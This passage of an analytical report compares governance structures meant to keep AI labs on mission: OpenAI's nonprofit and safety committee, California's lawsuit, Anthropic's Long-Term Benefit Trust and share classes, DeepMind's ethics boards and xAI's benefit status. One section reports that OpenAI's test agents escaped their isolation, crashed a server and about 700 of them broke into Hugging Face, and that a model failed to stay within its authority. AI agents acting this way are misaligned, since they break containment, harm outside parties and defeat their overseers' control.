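Critics also doubt that the company's directors are independent. Altman is the only manager among them, so OpenAI can say that it passes a narrow test of independence. But *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which OpenAI counts as a partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. These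 ties do not prove that anyone made a bad decision, but they could affect a director's judgment when a safety measure would cost OpenAI money.

The nonprofit also seems to have few people to supervise the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to this, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, where that division makes sense, but under the agreements the nonprofit is also supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

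OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due in late October 2026, but the company does not appear to have published it by then. The report could answer many of the critics' questions, including how OpenAI decides who counts as independent and what the safety committee has done.

### The missing word in the mission statement

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its nonprofit's tax filing. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as the latest step in a longer retreat, in which OpenAI also dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. The OpenAI Foundation now describes its mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

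Omitting "safely" from the mission on the tax form probably has little legal effect. The memorandum ties the mission to the wording of the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form does not amend. Delaware's account of the mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. OpenAI's wording has also varied before. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its 2016 application for tax exemption, which gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without the word "safely". The dissolved teams are a greater concern, because a safety committee of part-time directors depends on the company's staff to tell it about risks.

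### Whether the safety committee has used its power

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control is more than a formality. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had called that control "illusory" in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, but he did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI lost anything as a result.

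A much harder test came that summer. OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately in a closed test environment, had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

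OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but this attack happened during internal testing, before any release. Its authority also covers model development, so it could probably have objected to the tests if someone had told it about them. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

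In August, OpenAI slowed training while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted its largest training run on the 28th. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority during internal tests.

OpenAI does not appear to have attributed any of these decisions to the safety committee. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman described the September pause as a safety decision that the company took "at a real competitive cost", in the words of The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The committee may have ordered the pauses privately, or influenced managers without giving an order, since they knew it could block a release. But OpenAI was facing public anger and a state investigation by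 then, and its managers had their own reasons to stop models that were escaping their controls.

The pauses count against the strongest version of the critics' case, Lévesque's argument that the leading AI companies all choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI gave up time in a close race and held back a finished product. But it did so only after a serious attack, and its earlier decision to resume testing after the server crash fits Lévesque's argument better. The committee's records would show whether the nonprofit made a difference in either case.

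### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he named both the company and the Foundation as defendants. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance.

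According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

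Bonta brought his claims under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which apply to any business, instead of suing for breach of the memorandum. That was probably easier, because proving a breach of the mission-only rule requires showing what the directors considered when they made a decision, whereas a misleading statement or a dangerous test leaves better evidence. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The court might not settle what the memorandum requires of the nonprofit, but the case might bring out documents that help answer that question.

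The court order would matter far more than the fines. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. California also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

Bonta's suit also eases some doubts about relying on a state official. California has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. The state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum's first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.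 Bonta sued anyway, but only after agents had attacked another company. The agreement was supposed to let his office and the nonprofit catch such problems earlier.

### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). In late October it was still preparing for an offering, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI planned to list in 2027 or sooner.

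EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI explain to investors how the nonprofit's control could affect them. Bracy says OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to go public. If OpenAI tells investors plainly that the Foundation can halt a profitable product for safety reasons, they will find it harder to complain when this happens.

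A listing would also let more stockholders sue over the directors' balancing duty, since they would need only $2 million of stock between them instead of roughly $17 billion. Some might sue to defend the mission, but others could sue on the grounds that OpenAI is giving up too much profit.

The Foundation's powers depend on the Class N stock, so they do not end automatically when OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering. If OpenAI needs to weaken the Class N rights to attract investors, it can do so only with the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice.

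## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose most of its directors. Public shareholders do not have that right.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. He had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment documents and revised it over the next two years. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described them as "ceding control" of the board to outside experts. By the time of the listing, the founders also held a majority of the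 votes on most other matters, so the trust's power depends on how its control of the board interacts with the founders' votes.

### Why public benefit status was not enough

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But in a public benefit corporation (PBC), as in an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them.

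In its September 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance was a poor fit for AI because of externalities, the effects of a transaction on people outside it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or leave, but someone hurt by a weapon that a customer designed with Anthropic's AI has no contract to negotiate. The larger these externalities were, the less Anthropic expected such governance to protect the public.

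PBC status permits directors to consider these people but gives them no personal reason to do so. The trust was meant to supply one, because directors who owe their seats to the trustees have to consider what the trustees want. Anthropic expected the trust to play a part in rare decisions rather than everyday business. One example is whether managers test a new model properly for catastrophic risks when skipping those tests could get it to market first.

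### The 2023 design

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and cannot be sold by the trustees. The share lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In 2023 Anthropic said the number of directors they could elect would rise as the company passed certain dates and fundraising milestones, and would reach a majority of the board within four years "in any event".

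Anthropic must also notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company. This gives the trustees time to object or to replace their directors, but does not let them veto the actions.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so managers and investors have no vote on who joins later. Because the terms are short, a trustee who wants to confront the company needs the other trustees' support every year, and a cautious majority could quietly let that trustee's term run out.

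Morley and colleagues wrote that if the trustees neglect their duties, the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. The public has no such right. The people best placed to sue the trustees are therefore those the trust is meant to restrain, and they are more likely to sue over too much interference than too little.

### The stockholders' override

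The designers wanted a structure that would be hard to undo once a great deal of money was at stake, but they also thought an untested structure was unlikely to be right the first time. Their compromise allows most changes if the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders agree. It also has "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

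The required majority rises with the trust's power because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience. Its announcement gave no percentages.

Schelling's house buyer could make his bet harder to cancel by betting with many people. Anthropic's override also depends on many people. But Schelling's bettors stood to lose money by releasing the buyer, whereas stockholders might gain by releasing Anthropic. How much protection a high threshold gives therefore depends on how many stockholders care about the mission rather than mostly wanting the company to earn more.

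*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early forum post, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a similar criticism from a Harvard Law paper, that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. This power might matter even if investors never used it, because trustees who expected to lose such a vote would have good reason to avoid provoking one.

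These objections were hard to answer because the trust agreement is a private contract, which Anthropic had not published by October 2026. The listing does not appear to have changed that, although the prospectus describes the trust's powers in far more detail than the 2023 announcement did. The basic rights of the Class T share were never wholly hidden, since anyone can order a company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware.

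### Who the trustees have been

Nine people have served on the trust since 2023:

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | From 2023 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | From 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 |
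| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | Since January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left four months later for a government post on AI safety and has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The trust then had three members for more than a year, until Fontaine joined. Bahl and Robinson appear to have left by the time Stubbs filled the fifth seat, which would make Shah the only original trustee still serving.

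CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Stubbs joined the trust on 21 October 2026. The appointment brought the trust back to full membership five days before Anthropic made its prospectus public.

Christiano is the only trustee so far who became known for work in technical AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The later appointments support his conclusion, though Cuéllar helped lead a 2025 report for California on regulating advanced AI. When Cuéllar joined, Shah told Anthropic that the trust needed people who understood AI's effect on competition between nations.

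There is a reasonable case for choosing generalists as trustees, since their main job is to pick directors. A former central banker has long experience of judging executives and making unpopular decisions. Trustees can also hire technical advisers. But they have to notice a problem before they know what advice to ask for, and they depend on Anthropic's staff for most of what they learn. OpenAI's old board complained of this difficulty before it dismissed Sam Altman.

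### How the trust filled its seats on the board

Under the original 2021 plan, the trust's predecessor was to elect its first director in 2023. The trust made its first appointment in May 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. It reportedly gained the right to choose three of Anthropic's five directors that November, but it did not appoint its second director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025.

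In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held a majority of the seven board seats, which meant there were four of them. Observers could identify Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan but disagreed about whether the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, or Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, who had sat on the board since before the trust existed. If it was Daniela Amodei, the trust's majority included a founder, although it was supposed to be independent of the founders.

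After Kreps left on 22 May 2026, the trust had at most three of the six directors, so its majority had lasted less than two months. Anthropic announced no timetable for replacing him.

Anthropic kept its 2023 promise to give the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, and did so well within four years. The trust was slow to use that right. If the November 2024 date is correct, about 17 months passed before its appointees made up a majority. Finding suitable directors takes time, and nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked any candidates. But each empty seat meant one fewer director accountable to the trust, while the company released several generations of models and raised tens of billions of dollars.

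There is no public record of the trust opposing management. For example, no trustee is known to have objected in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The trustees might have objected in private, or they might have agreed with every decision. Since the trust publishes no minutes or reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it supervises management effectively in private or not at all.

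### The share classes at the listing

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for a stock market listing, on 26 October 2026 and amended it before trading began. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
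| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of Class T directors |

Classes E, F and T carry votes but no claim on profits. Anthropic's Class N shares are the reverse of OpenAI's Class N shares, which give OpenAI's nonprofit control of the board.

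The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders each held about 241 million to 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, or about 1.7 billion in total, including some stock options. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they gave away 80% of these shares, they would keep about 340 million, and their 50.1% of the votes would not change.

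Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of them can normally decide how to use the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if the founders are deadlocked on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, 60% of the Class F vote also goes in favour, so the public investors in effect decide the matter.

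That is the main way public investors could win against some of the founders. They do have votes, although the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) said they would have "zero voice" in running the company. But those votes cannot defeat the founders while the founders agree. Even a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and no say over the directors whom the trust elects.

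In a draft of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

### Whether the trust chooses three directors or four

Accounts of the filing agree that Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, four of seven, but differ on how freely the trust chooses the fourth.

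The most detailed account is Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of a CTV News report. It says the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

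This reconciles the two descriptions. The trust can fill three seats without anyone's permission, and only its candidate can fill the fourth, so it can be counted as having three seats or four. A rewrite is a weak source for a point this important, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters article, supports part of it by confirming that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

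She can do so because of a Nasdaq exemption. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's formal power over the board has therefore let a founder join the committee that can reject the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

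### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% applies to general matters and does not by itself let them take away the trust's powers. Libnanews notes that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. His reading fits the other accounts, since Class E gives employees a vote on only a few matters and has no obvious use unless those include changes to the structure.

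The founders therefore need the employees' support to remove the trust's powers. The Harvard criticism also applies less directly now. In June it was reasonable to worry that outside investors would use the override. If the override counts the Class F votes, investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders, because everyone else together holds 49.9% of the votes.

The founders would be much closer to the threshold. If it were 75% of the votes, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the remaining votes. At 85%, they would need about 70% of them. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these votes. These percentages are illustrative, and Class E votes would change the figures, but the founders have a large advantage under any threshold that counts their special share.

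### If the trust opposed the founders

Suppose a new model does badly in safety tests. The trustees want to delay it by six months, and the founders want to release it.

The trustees cannot order a delay or dismiss Dario Amodei, because the trust can act only through the board. They could replace the three directors they choose freely with people who favour a delay. The founders' votes decide who fills the three shareholder seats, so those directors would probably support the release, leaving the seventh director with the deciding vote.

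If the seventh director sided with the trust, the board could order the delay by four votes to three and dismiss Amodei if he refused. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust would lose the vote, and the founders' allies on the nominating committee could stop the trust from replacing that director.

A vacancy would produce a tie of three votes to three. Managers can normally release a product unless the board stops them, so a tied board would let the release go ahead. But a tie would favour the trust on decisions that need the board's approval, such as selling the company.

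If the founders lost a board vote, they could still use the override. They would have to persuade employees to help them take power from the trustees, perhaps during a public argument about safety. They might also need the board's approval, because amending the certificate normally requires a board resolution, and a board that had just sided with the trust could refuse to pass one. The failsafe provisions may avoid that step, but Anthropic has not explained how they would work in practice.

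The founders would probably win such a dispute because they need the support of either the seventh director or the employees. The trust needs the director's support and also needs enough employees to refuse to join an override.

OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests that employees might side with their CEO over the trustees. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman, when their only leverage was a threat to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also have formal votes, though they might support trustees who could point to a specific failed test.

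In November 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. Time reported that he told them it could not. His answer is reasonable on procedure, because the trustees would have to change the board before the chief executive could be dismissed. It is less convincing about what would happen after a dismissal, when the board would depend on staff and suppliers just as OpenAI's did.

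Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Class N keeps business partners from voting, but Anthropic must still pay them what it owes. A long pause would cut Anthropic's income but leave most of these obligations in place, and every director would know that, including those the trust had chosen.

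### After the founders leave

The founders' special share can expire. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this process, which would take about 18 months in total. Founder LLC could also be dissolved earlier.

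The Class T share would survive, so the trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and holders of Class A shares would elect the rest. These changes would make the trust stronger on the board, where it would no longer face a united group of founders. But the trust would lose the founders' protection against investors, since Class F would no longer stop outsiders from assembling a supermajority. The danger that the Harvard paper described in June 2026 would then be much more serious.

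Anthropic's one prepared defence is to stagger its board elections once Class F ends. Its directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so investors will vote on only some of the seats each year. KSL notes that most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders, an effect Anthropic wants. If the Class T share ever reached someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

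### What the arrangement protects against

The trust protects Anthropic well against the ordinary threat of impatient investors electing directors who care only about profit. Investors cannot do that while the trust fills most of the board.

The override is defensible. If no one could overrule the trustees, five people who choose their own successors might control a company worth well over a trillion dollars, with no obvious way to correct them if they became foolish or corrupt. OpenAI's structure changed three times in six years, so Anthropic was right to expect mistakes in its own. A better version would have a public threshold and require the agreement of someone with no financial interest in the result, such as a court or a regulator.

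The trust gives the public much less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the structure works best if their judgment stays good. The founders do have more at stake in Anthropic's mission than most investors, and a decision that needs a majority of seven people is safer than one person's. But they are also the most likely to believe that the mission requires Anthropic to stay ahead, and all seven would become much richer if it did.

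The filing also gives no way to tell whether Anthropic is benefiting humanity. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The company's own directors will then decide what counts as a benefit. Head Topics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only to a limited extent.

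### Evidence from Danish foundations

No company has tested a structure quite like Anthropic's over a long period, but foundations in Denmark have controlled companies under a similar arrangement for more than a century. They control several of the country's largest, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives the foundation a controlling stake and cannot take it back, and the foundation's board must follow the purpose in its charter.

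*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of the model often say that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. Those figures imply that a foundation-owned company has about a 1.3% chance of disappearing in any year, compared with 5.6% for other companies.

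The foundations may not deserve all the credit, because founders usually give away companies that are already successful, and successful companies tend to last longer whoever owns them. Survival is also different from keeping a promise that costs money, since a brewery can prosper for a century without having to choose between its profits and public safety.

Anthropic's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation also have important legal differences. The foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes, so it shares in any losses its decisions cause, and other stockholders can't outvote it. A public authority supervises Danish foundations. Anthropic's trust owns no capital, has no comparable supervisor and can lose its powers in a vote.

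Even so, Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can use its power over a very large listed company. In late 2025 its foundation wanted faster changes than the board did, and the chair and six other directors left. The foundation had a commercial aim, which was to regain market share from a competitor in weight-loss drugs. Anthropic's trustees would use the same kind of power to slow their company down, with the founders' votes against them.

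Another Danish study bears on how close the trustees should be to those founders. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. The companies tended to perform better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for example by having fewer people serve on both boards. The study measured financial performance, so it cannot show that distance protects a mission. But the same reasoning applies, since overseers who are separate from managers can judge them more freely. Anthropic's trustees have some of that distance because they hold no shares and choose their own successors. They lose part of it when they fill the deciding seat on the board, because they need the consent of a committee that includes Anthropic's president.

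## Structures tried and dropped at DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders planned for their trust from the start, when investors could still accept the founders' terms or decline to invest. DeepMind's founders also asked for protection early, but they were selling the whole company. Elon Musk later gave his company xAI a public benefit status that its owners could remove without anyone else's consent.

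### The ethics board in the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When the company was sold to Google in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee their technology.

The most specific public description of that promise appeared five years later. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarises a magazine profile that cited a person familiar with the deal. According to this person, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

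If that is accurate, the promise went further than OpenAI's AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have lost its licence to OpenAI's most valuable technology. Google would have lost control of technology its own subsidiary had made.

The same source claimed the board had solid legal backing. The claim is hard to assess because neither company has published the agreement. Outsiders don't know how it defined AGI, who could sue over it, or how the parties could change it.

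The sale also weakened the agreement, because Google, as DeepMind's owner, could ordinarily choose the directors who would decide whether DeepMind insisted on its rights. Schelling's house buyer could not cancel his bet without a third person's consent, but Google owned the company whose consent it needed. Giving enforceable rights to somebody outside Google would have avoided this problem, but there is no public evidence that the agreement did so. The founders' most obvious protection was that they could resign and Google wanted to keep them.

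DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board. 9to5Google mentions a rumour that all three founders were members. When The Guardian asked DeepMind again for details, Nick Bostrom defended the quiet, arguing that a board concerned with long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. He also couldn't think of another small group that had been bought by a large company and had set up a way to police the buyer's use of its inventions. (Bostrom later advised DeepMind's ethics research unit.)

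Press accounts describe one meeting of the board, in 2015 at the offices of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk attended, and later that year he helped found OpenAI. A board whose main power begins when AGI arrives would need to know DeepMind's research well enough to recognise that moment, even if it might not need to meet often. Nothing public suggests that this board followed the work closely.

DeepMind was more open about a panel it created in 2016 to review its health unit's work with Britain's National Health Service. In 2018 DeepMind's commercial health work moved to Google's own health division, which raised fears about patients' data. Google then reportedly disbanded the panel in 2019 (Engadget, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). Less than a month earlier, Google had also cancelled a planned external council on advanced technology after critics objected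 to some of its members. The health panel's fate shows that a parent company can escape a subsidiary's overseers by moving the work they oversee.

### The attempt to become a separate company

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. If they had considered the 2014 agreement secure, they would have had less reason to do so.

Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the talks. Among other things, the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

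In Britain, the usual structure of this kind is a company limited by guarantee, which press accounts said DeepMind had in mind. Such a company has no shares, and its members each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. The members normally elect the directors, and the company's articles can require it to spend its income on a stated purpose instead of distributing it.

Under this structure, Google could not have gained more votes by investing more money, sold DeepMind, or collected its profits as dividends. It would have needed a contract to use DeepMind's technology, and a board that Google did not appoint could have attached conditions to that contract. But DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its staff and computers. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in 2023 and still struggled against a company that supplied OpenAI's computing power.

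Google has not explained publicly why it refused. The most likely reasons are financial. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and another company in the group waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Independence would have meant asking Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer owned. DeepMind also provided research and development services to other group companies, according to its accounts for 2021 (DeepMind, 2022). After a split, Google would have had to buy or license that work from an organisation with its own priorities.

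The founders also had much less bargaining power than in 2014, when they could have refused to sell. By the end of the talks, they were asking Google to give up control that it had already paid for. Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, would have had to justify that to its stockholders.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge named the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body, and said the status of the 2014 board was unclear. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet and still had "operational autonomy". The founders had wanted a legal right, but this autonomy covered how DeepMind ran its daily work, and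 Google could change it.

In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete with ChatGPT. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds Google's main AI products, so separating it now would be far more expensive than in 2021.

Nearly all of this history comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed sources. The company accounts confirm that DeepMind worked for the rest of the group, but they don't show what the founders proposed or what Google promised. This makes a more recent complaint hard to judge. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. The commentary argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. If the sale agreement did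 contain that condition, only its text could show whether Google has broken it, changed it or obtained a release from it.

According to the same commentary, Hassabis has since proposed a standards body within the US government that would govern every company building the most advanced models. Google could not dissolve such a body by reorganising a subsidiary. Hassabis compares it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

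### Who reviews DeepMind's work now

By early 2026 four internal bodies shared the task of reviewing Google's most advanced AI. Their powers appear in Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*:

| Body | Who runs it or sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs | Evaluates research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
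| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyses extreme risks from AGI and recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Gives Alphabet's board and management its views on the long-term effects of AGI |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to make decisions. It could presumably refuse to approve a model, much as the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release. But Google can change or abolish its forum whenever it likes, while OpenAI's committee is backed by a contract and an agreement with California.

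The advisory councils may still have considerable influence. Legg has thought about the dangers of AGI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, and the AGI Futures Council brings the subject before people who can overrule Google's managers. But none of the councils has the power over AGI that the 2014 board was supposed to have. The Responsibility and Safety Council also applies principles that Google can rewrite, as it did in 2025 when it removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

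*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for DeepMind on 5 August 2026. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. The role may give Hassabis more influence over Alphabet's strategy, but he no longer runs the laboratory he founded and whose independence he had negotiated for.

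Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into Google's global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Separating reviewers from the people who build the models could in principle make them more independent, but it helps less if their new managers are responsible for defending the company to governments.

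The August announcement also described a structure closer to what DeepMind's founders had once wanted. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, was leaving after 27 years to start an independent public benefit corporation with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google would be a founding investor and supply cloud computing. Google was evidently willing to back a research company it did not fully own, as long as it did not have to give up one it already owned.

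### xAI's public benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's impact and a published report.

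xAI's stated purpose did not mention AI or safety, and it was so broad that the company could have cited almost any useful product as evidence of a positive impact. Anthropic's stated purpose is also broad, but Anthropic added a trust with the right to choose directors. xAI does not appear to have given any outsider a comparable power. Its owners could end its benefit corporation status by changing the company's own documents, without the agreement of any regulator, court or charity.

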